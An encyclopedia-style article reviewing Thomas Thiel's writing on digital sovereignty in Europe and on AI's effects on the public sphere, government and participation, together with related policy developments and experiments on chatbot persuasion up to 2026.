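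Thiel's alternative comes from his republicanism. He argues that politicians can shape digital technology without seeking full autonomy if they aim to keep the space of politics structurally open. Free societies, he writes, have better, more limited and more democratic equivalents for what people hope to get from sovereignty. He does not list them, and an official choosing a cloud provider would learn little from the advice. In the article, Thiel would rather give up the term "digital sovereignty", whereas the joint essay ends with the hope of finding ways to "truly democratise digital sovereignty".

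He took the argument to a wider public on 26 January 2021 with an article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, "Das Problem mit der digitalen Souveränität" ("The Problem with Digital Sovereignty"). In *The Digital Leviathan*, Thielmann and Borbach (2025) cite it for a point in sovereignty's favour, that the concept moved away from its absolutist origins once citizens became the true sovereign and democratic control balanced the concentration of power. Thiel had granted some of this in 2020 but thought the old criticism still applied. The history weakens his case a little, because if citizens could democratise sovereignty once, they might also democratise its digital form.

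*Digitale Souveränität* (2021), a German chapter Thiel wrote with Pohle, addresses progressives in particular. They do not deny the good structural and economic reasons to want more self-determination. But they call it a "Kurzschluss", a short circuit in reasoning, when people with emancipatory politics adopt the concept as it is now used, which treats sovereignty, democracy and European values as one thing. They recommend arguing directly for democracy and the common good.

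Both are milder, in different ways, in later texts they wrote separately. In *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty*, Pohle (2023) rejects the charge that Europe's policy is protectionism or a step towards authoritarian control. She reads it as a sign that Europeans have lost faith in the "free and open Internet", an ideal that always served American economic and foreign policy as well. They discovered that they depended on infrastructure others control, on a few foreign companies, and on the rivalry between the United States and China. She sees the debate as the first stage in a search for a new vision, though she doubts that "sovereignty", a word associated with control and authority, is a good foundation for one.

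Thiel and Kailitz (2024), in *Digital Infrastructures and Sovereignty*, use the term without calling for its abolition. They repeat that people too often equate state control with democratisation, and add that full independence would be enormously expensive for any single state. They also say more about individuals, who need voice and exit. Voice means users can object to how a service works and get it changed. Exit means they can leave for an alternative, such as an open-source program. Even open-source programs need access to data networks, so the law has to secure the right to use these networks. This gives some content to the openness that Thiel had left abstract in 2020.

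### The European record since 2020

Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, goes further than Thiel in "Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace" (2020), arguing that territorial sovereignty does not fit cyberspace at all and that cyberspace should instead be treated as a global commons. Pohle and Thiel share part of his concern and cite his earlier book on the danger that national rules will split the internet. But his conclusion conflicts with much of their analysis. If platform companies already rule parts of the digital world, keeping states out leaves those companies in charge, and multi-stakeholder bodies cannot issue binding decisions against them.

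Another objection is that all this is only talk. In "Digital sovereignty – rhetoric and reality" (2024), Gerda Falkner and colleagues ask whether European policy has changed or only the language politicians use to present it. Regulation itself has changed. Pohle cites the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two EU laws that impose duties on large platforms, as evidence of the trend.

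Industrial policy has achieved less. Gaia-X, one of the essay's examples, became an association that develops standards and labels rather than a European rival to the American cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined it, and Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, announced its departure in 2021. The critics whom Pohle and Thiel quoted in 2020 were largely right.

Germany and France tried again at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, where companies promised €12 billion in private investment. Hassel and Kitsch (2025), in *European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency*, objected that the summit treated sovereignty as a question of how much infrastructure Europe can build rather than who controls it. The Berlin Declaration of the same month, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), defines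 digital sovereignty as the ability of the EU and its member states to act autonomously and choose their own solutions.

In June 2026 the German and French governments published a longer definition, which Germany's digital ministry presented in *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). It has six dimensions, each with criteria such as whether a provider's top holding company has its headquarters in the EU, or whether a customer can change provider within a reasonable time and at reasonable cost. The definition is the most direct test so far of the essay's claim that digital sovereignty is a way of talking and not a legal concept. If the EU writes such criteria into its procurement law, as the ministers hope, digital sovereignty will become a legal category and that claim will be out of date.

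That has not happened yet. The paper is not binding, and a product can offset weaknesses in one dimension with strengths in another, which leaves officials plenty of room to disagree. The European Commission's "Tech Sovereignty Package" takes an indirect route, through standards, public demand and open-source software, according to Table.Media's *Tech sovereignty package* (2026).

The definition also supports the essay by leaving out individuals. It names only the EU, states, administrations and private organisations as those who should be able to act independently. Citizens' digital literacy appears under "economic capabilities", next to skilled employment. The paper mentions users elsewhere, for instance where employers introduce new technology at work, but individuals' claim to digital sovereignty, which Pohle and Thiel had found so strong in Germany, has become a minor item. The paper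 also gives some support to the essay's warning about control. Its criteria include better legal and technical conditions for criminal investigations, and its passage on protecting data lists cyberattacks and foreign laws as dangers but not access by European authorities. It does, however, call for mandatory privacy-enhancing technologies.

German proposals from the summer of 2026 show how broadly the term can be applied. In *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa*, published by the Bundesbank in July, Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus start from the figure that Europe imports 80 percent of its digital infrastructure and technology. They suggest that several countries together found an "AI Airbus", a company modelled on the aircraft maker, to build a European language model. They also rate each measure from 1 to 5 for its effect on digital sovereignty. An EU-wide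 contract through which public bodies could buy from European cloud providers scores 5, and the same kind of contract with two or three American providers scores 4.

A joint contract might well give European authorities more bargaining power, but it would also tie them more closely to the companies whose dominance set off the debate. The paper also calls for a simpler and slimmer AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. But Rebecca Lenhard, the Greens' digital spokesperson in the German parliament, counts that law as a form of digital sovereignty and warns against weakening it. Both sides appeal to digital sovereignty, as the essay would lead one to expect.

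In her interview *Europe must have the courage to set its own digital standards* (Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung), Lenhard also makes the more basic complaint that the federal government proclaims sovereignty while paying for dependence. She says the digital ministry does not intend to draw up an overview of where the state depends on foreign suppliers. She considers France and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein better examples. France has ordered its administration to switch to a European video conferencing system, and Schleswig-Holstein has gradually moved its offices to software it considers sovereign. In October the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the campaign group behind *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), accused the government of hoping that American data centres on German soil would make the country safe, and of planning to let its intelligence services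 use Google's cloud software. These criticisms come from an opposition politician and a pressure group, but the changes in France and Schleswig-Holstein show that the rhetoric can lead to action.

Some critics have now followed Thiel's recommendation to look for another word. Blankertz (2026), in *Digitale Souveränität*, argues that the EU's plans copy Donald Trump's logic of the right of the strongest and even deepen dependence, and proposes solidarity and collective self-determination instead. Mollen, Piétron and Rohde (2026), in *Von Souveränität zu Selbstbestimmung*, also want to replace sovereignty with self-determination, with infrastructure that serves the common good. The new word sounds less like command, but Pohle and Thiel had already described all three kinds of sovereignty claim as claims to self-determination. Under either term, a government that stores patient records domestically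 would still have to decide whether the state, the data centres or the patients come first.

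## AI and democracy: Thiel's position from 2021 to 2026

Thiel repeats his objection to digital sovereignty in his work on artificial intelligence. Frauke Rostalski, a legal scholar, and Thiel wrote the chapter *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für demokratische Partizipation* (2021) for a working group of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities. They complain that Europeans far too often equate state regulation of technology with democracy. They understand democracy as a way of life in which citizens form positions, argue about them in public and change their minds, while institutions turn the views of the current majority into policy. They ask what people need to keep living this way in a society full of AI.

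### Delegation and autonomy

Rostalski and Thiel warn against two common mistakes about AI. People overestimate it when they take talk of autonomous intelligence literally and imagine something outside society and possibly superior to it. They underestimate it when they conclude that its reliance on statistics and tidy data will confine it to a few niches. The second warning has proved correct. The first conflates whether AI is a product of society with whether it can surpass people, because a technology can be a product of society and still outperform people at many tasks.

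The important change for democracy is in everyday action. A woman might let an AI assistant choose her news, answer routine messages and book her appointments. She has then made one general decision, that software should act on her past preferences, and no longer deals with individual cases. Rostalski and Thiel concede that this is not strictly a delegation of decisions, because she made the first decision herself. But she has given up the freedom to depart from her past preferences in a particular case.

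They then draw on a philosophical tradition going back to Kant, Fichte and Hegel, in which people form their identity by acting in the world. Someone who acts less may lose practical skills, and in time creative and emotional ones, and may stop seeing herself as the author of her own life. They argue that such a person will also take no interest in the affairs of the community. This danger can arise when AI takes over a few important areas of life or many trivial ones.

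The last step is the weakest. Rostalski and Thiel say themselves that automation frees people for other things, and the woman could spend her free evening at a council meeting. They offer no data on whether people who delegate more take part less. As in Thiel's work on the EU, the theory depends on an assumption about what motivates citizens. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that weighing options takes practice, and that people who get little of it in daily life may be worse at it in politics.

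Rostalski and Thiel's remedy starts with awareness, so that people consider when and how far to rely on AI. They also raise the possibility of protections that do not depend on self-control, but do not name any. They want people to use the technology inventively, as users did with hashtags, which developed differently across regions and subcultures.

Rostalski and Thiel demand that the use of AI stay recognisable, because none of this works if people can't tell that they are dealing with AI. Developers have long aimed for the opposite, from the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner takes it for a human, to today's voice assistants. Hiding the calculation keeps people from responding to how it shapes their choices, and it also hides the economic interests behind it. Companies and governments choose to hide AI for economic or political reasons, not out of technical necessity,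 so regulators can intervene.

Rostalski and Thiel want users to be able to see how input, emphasis and output are related, and that the output could have been different. For example, an assistant that summarises a pension reform might show how the summary would change if it gave more weight to younger workers. A label reading "made with AI" would not achieve this, and they distrust transparency as a cure-all because it often overwhelms people. They hope citizens could use AI in this way to question and even contest political decisions. But they are rather quick to assume that such annotation is feasible despite the systems' opacity. An explanation can read well without matching the calculation that produced the result.

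Also in 2021, Thiel and Jeanette Hofmann, the principal investigator of his Berlin group, published the article "Schleichende Übernahme" ("Creeping Takeover"). Rostalski and Thiel, who also expect AI to change social practices gradually, cite it where they decline to speculate further about what the transformation will look like.

### The public sphere

Two years later, after ChatGPT had made AI a public topic, Thiel organised the subject differently. His essay "KI und Demokratie: Entwicklungspfade" ("AI and Democracy: Paths of Development") appeared in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a magazine issue by Zweig, Otte and colleagues from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. It examines the public sphere, government and participation, a division Thiel has kept since.

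In March 2024 he and Susanne Kailitz wrote two short papers for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. One is on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, and the other is on analytical AI, which finds patterns in data to classify, predict or simulate. Generative AI matters most for the public sphere and analytical AI for government, although the two overlap.

Generative AI makes media easier to produce and alter, so many more people can make a convincing fake. Thiel distinguishes this deliberate disinformation from misinformation, which arises without intent to deceive. Thiel and Kailitz explain in *Generative künstliche Intelligenz und politische Willensbildung* that developers optimise the systems for convincing answers rather than correct ones. Synthetic texts may then end up in the training data of later models, which would pass the errors on. A personal assistant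 adds to the problem because nobody besides its user is there to object.

Thiel's main worry, however, is the loss of trust. In the 2023 essay he argues that large-scale and lasting manipulation is difficult in a country like Germany, which has varied media, broad political education and many other ways for people to check a story. He sees a greater danger in the slow erosion of the conditions for public debate. The mere accusation that media can be faked may, over time, lead people to believe them less. A minister recorded taking a bribe, for instance, can call the recording a fake, and listeners who have heard many warnings about fakes may believe her. Warnings about manipulation can therefore do harm themselves, and Thiel later called them a double-edged sword.

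Assistants and search engines that answer in full sentences could speed up this erosion. They draw readers away from newspapers, which lose income, and give a few international companies the role editors used to have. Thiel and Kailitz point out that these companies constantly make moderation decisions when they adjust their models. Thiel also thinks generative AI could make the filter bubble theory, the idea that algorithms show people only what they already want to hear, more plausible. Research has largely undermined the theory for search engines and social networks, but a single smooth answer hides disagreement more thoroughly than a list of links.

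His remedies target the media system. In Thiel (2025), *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie*, the slides of a lecture in Mainz, he calls for clearer responsibility for the sources and quality of data, rules on paying for the use of information, and new models for good journalism. He warns against relying only on technical solutions such as watermarks and fact-checking. In the University of Erfurt's summary of a newspaper interview, *Interview with the Salzburger Nachrichten*, he doubts that individual media literacy is a sensible defence against audio deepfakes and prefers regulation. By contrast, much of his 2021 chapter with Rostalski was about what individuals should learn.

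His tone has varied more than his argument. He is gloomiest in the 2024 paper, where he and Kailitz fear that small, strategic groups could subvert the public sphere, and that the conditions for rational and inclusive debate will worsen if the technology spreads without regulation. According to the calmer 2025 slides, AI had so far not fundamentally changed the dynamics of the previous decade, and people often overestimated the effect of manipulation.

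### How persuasive are chatbots?

Several large experiments published in 2025 make that last claim harder to defend as a general claim. In "The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence", published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models set up to change their minds about political issues, 707 in all. The researchers then compared the participants' views with those of a control group. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The models were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the conversations that the researchers followed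 up, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

Hause Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates instead of issues in "Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues", published in *Nature*. They randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), opposition voters moved by about 10 points. These effects are larger than those usually found for campaign videos.

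The experiments show that a conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions, sometimes considerably, and that part of the change can last for weeks. But Thiel's 2023 argument was about whole societies, where people encounter many messages and can ignore most of them. In the experiments, participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot and were not exposed to a rival one.

Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues took this difference into account in a 2025 study with 10,417 participants. They found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. In their simulations, persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional methods, but campaigns could expand those much more easily. This supports Thiel's emphasis on distribution, at least for campaigns that have to find an audience first.

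Assistants differ because people choose to consult them, so a company that wanted its assistant to favour a party would already have an audience. The experiments suggest that Thiel's reassurance about manipulation was too general, and they strengthen his worry about who controls the assistants. They also support his and Kailitz's point that convincing answers can be wrong. None of them measures whether people come to distrust public communication as a whole, so his claim that such distrust is the greater danger remains untested.

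### Government

Supporters of analytical AI hope it will correct known weaknesses of representative democracy, such as short time horizons and slow reactions. With it, public authorities could decide faster, take more account of individual circumstances and simulate a policy before adopting it. Supporters expect AI to increase what political scientists call "output legitimacy", citizens' acceptance of a government because of its results.

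The first risk comes from the data. If police patrol more where past records show many arrests, they will make more arrests there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. Governments also tend to introduce such systems where they want to save money, for example in border surveillance, policing and welfare, and the people affected are often those least able to defend themselves.

Thiel and Kailitz, in *Analytische künstliche Intelligenz und Repräsentation*, add that responsibility becomes diffuse. An official can present a decision as the unavoidable result of a calculation, even though people chose the data and the objective. They acknowledge that the technology often does better than people at tasks such as image recognition. But it works with probabilities and usually doesn't give the reasons a citizen would need to appeal a decision.

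Dependence on private suppliers makes this worse. In the 2025 slides, Thiel speaks of a privatisation of the instruments of rule and of a double opacity, meaning that the method is hard to understand and property rights keep outsiders from examining it. Suppose a city refuses a woman housing benefit because software rates her application as suspicious. Her caseworker can't explain the rating, the supplier treats the model as a trade secret, and the city has no staff who could build a replacement. Thiel's Heidelberg version of *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie* (2025) describes the consequence as a loss of the possibility to contest and revise decisions.

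In 2023 Thiel wrote that people subject to public power must be able to understand how they are governed and to oppose abuses effectively. He had earlier applied this republican standard to the EU. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, he gave a lecture in Hagen on AI and democracy from "a republican perspective".

Even so, Thiel rejects the view that government by data is incompatible with self-determination. He finds it ironic that critics who hold this view share the enthusiasts' technological determinism, since both underrate people's ability to turn a technology into a political issue. As evidence, he cites the work of the organisation AlgorithmWatch and protests in Britain and the Netherlands. These cases show that resistance is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds. People also usually have to discover that an algorithm has harmed them before they can protest.

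As a remedy, he wants the state to build up its own expertise and staff, avoid dependence, and plan for the long term instead of running one project after another. He adds in the Heidelberg slides that the state faces ethical limits on experimenting that companies do not. The advice is sensible but expensive, and if automation requires more qualified staff, it loses much of its appeal for the offices that introduced it to save money.

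### Participation

Thiel considers his third field the most speculative. Governments could use AI to explain policies, answer questions and summarise citizens' proposals. He mentions the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements on which members of a divided group can agree. Citizens could also use AI to organise themselves. In 2023 he found few signs of this and said that proposals for bots that take part in politics on citizens' behalf were rare. The 2025 Heidelberg slides include a page on one such proposal, by the physicist César Hidalgo, to replace politicians with software agents that represent their users' preferences.

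Thiel doubts that there is much demand, because citizens already leave many opportunities to participate unused. Well-organised groups would probably benefit most, and lobbyists could swamp consultations with easily generated text. Thiel and Kailitz also expect frustration if politicians let AI answer letters, because the exchange is then only simulated.

He sees stronger evidence for the opposite trend, politicians' reliance on data about citizens' behaviour, which he had described with Berg and Rakowski in 2020. Forms of participation that demand a lot of citizens are reputed to be ineffective and unfair, while an election every few years does not satisfy people who expect to be heard. Measuring behaviour seems to solve both problems, and it covers everyone, including those who never attend a meeting. Opinion polling once seemed to offer the same advantage. Thiel and Kailitz fear that governments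 could eventually seek approval by running efficiently and smoothly, and that elections would lose their central place.

They concede that active participation and media debate also favour privileged people, so data on behaviour might represent a night-shift worker better than a citizens' forum does. But data about her bus journeys show only which of the existing buses she takes. A planner can't learn from them that she would rather have a different shift, or that she changed her mind after talking to her colleagues. In Thiel's conception of democracy, forming and revising a position is part of what citizens do, and measuring behaviour leaves it out.

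If parties run data-driven campaigns that send each small group its own promises, voters may also forget that a party is supposed to represent a compromise. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this tailoring is less powerful than Thiel and Kailitz expected, but voters could still lose sight of what the party promised everyone else.

In 2025 Thiel calls for "Demokratisierung der KI statt KI für Demokratie", democratising AI instead of using AI for democracy. He also recommends experiments with participation on the same slide, so this is best understood as an order of priorities. Society should first gain control over AI, with particular attention to weak groups, and only then expect AI to improve democracy. In 2023 he had called for citizens to have a say in how AI is developed and used, and for institutions able to defend public interests against technical possibilities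 and economic incentives. He does not say what these institutions should look like or whether they could stop a product. This makes it hard to tell how his proposal differs from ordinary regulation, which he and Rostalski had considered too narrow an idea of democracy.

### Regulation, risk and the pace of development

Thiel takes no position in these texts on the EU AI Act, catastrophic risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). In 2023 he did remark that current regulatory proposals dealt mainly with data and with particular uses, such as facial recognition, and he wanted them to go further. His syllabus for a master's seminar, *Intelligente Maschinen, intelligentere Politik* (Thiel, 2024), includes readings on the AI Act and on the regulation of the most advanced models, but it does not show what he thinks of them.

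Thiel comes closest to calling for slower AI development in his 2025 slides, with the phrase "Kontrolle und Begrenzung der Entwicklung" (control and limitation of development). It appears in brackets after the advice to strengthen existing democratic institutions, and he does not specify what they should limit. In the same magazine issue as his essay, the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier attacked the 2023 open letter that demanded a pause in AI development, calling the demand a smokescreen motivated by marketing. Thiel's essay does not mention the letter. According to a University of Erfurt announcement, his chair hosted a lecture in June 2025 by the social scientist Max Schnetker on longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. The invitation does not show what Thiel thinks of that view.

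His general advice in 2025 was "Don't panic", but he also advised taking the matter seriously and starting from how society adopts AI rather than from technical forecasts. In June 2026 he gave an online lecture for the university in Weingarten with the same title as the 2023 essay. The announcement, *Artificial intelligence ring seminar* (Thiel and Kolb, 2026), lists the same three fields, along with a discussion of what effective regulation could look like, the point on which his earlier texts are least specific.
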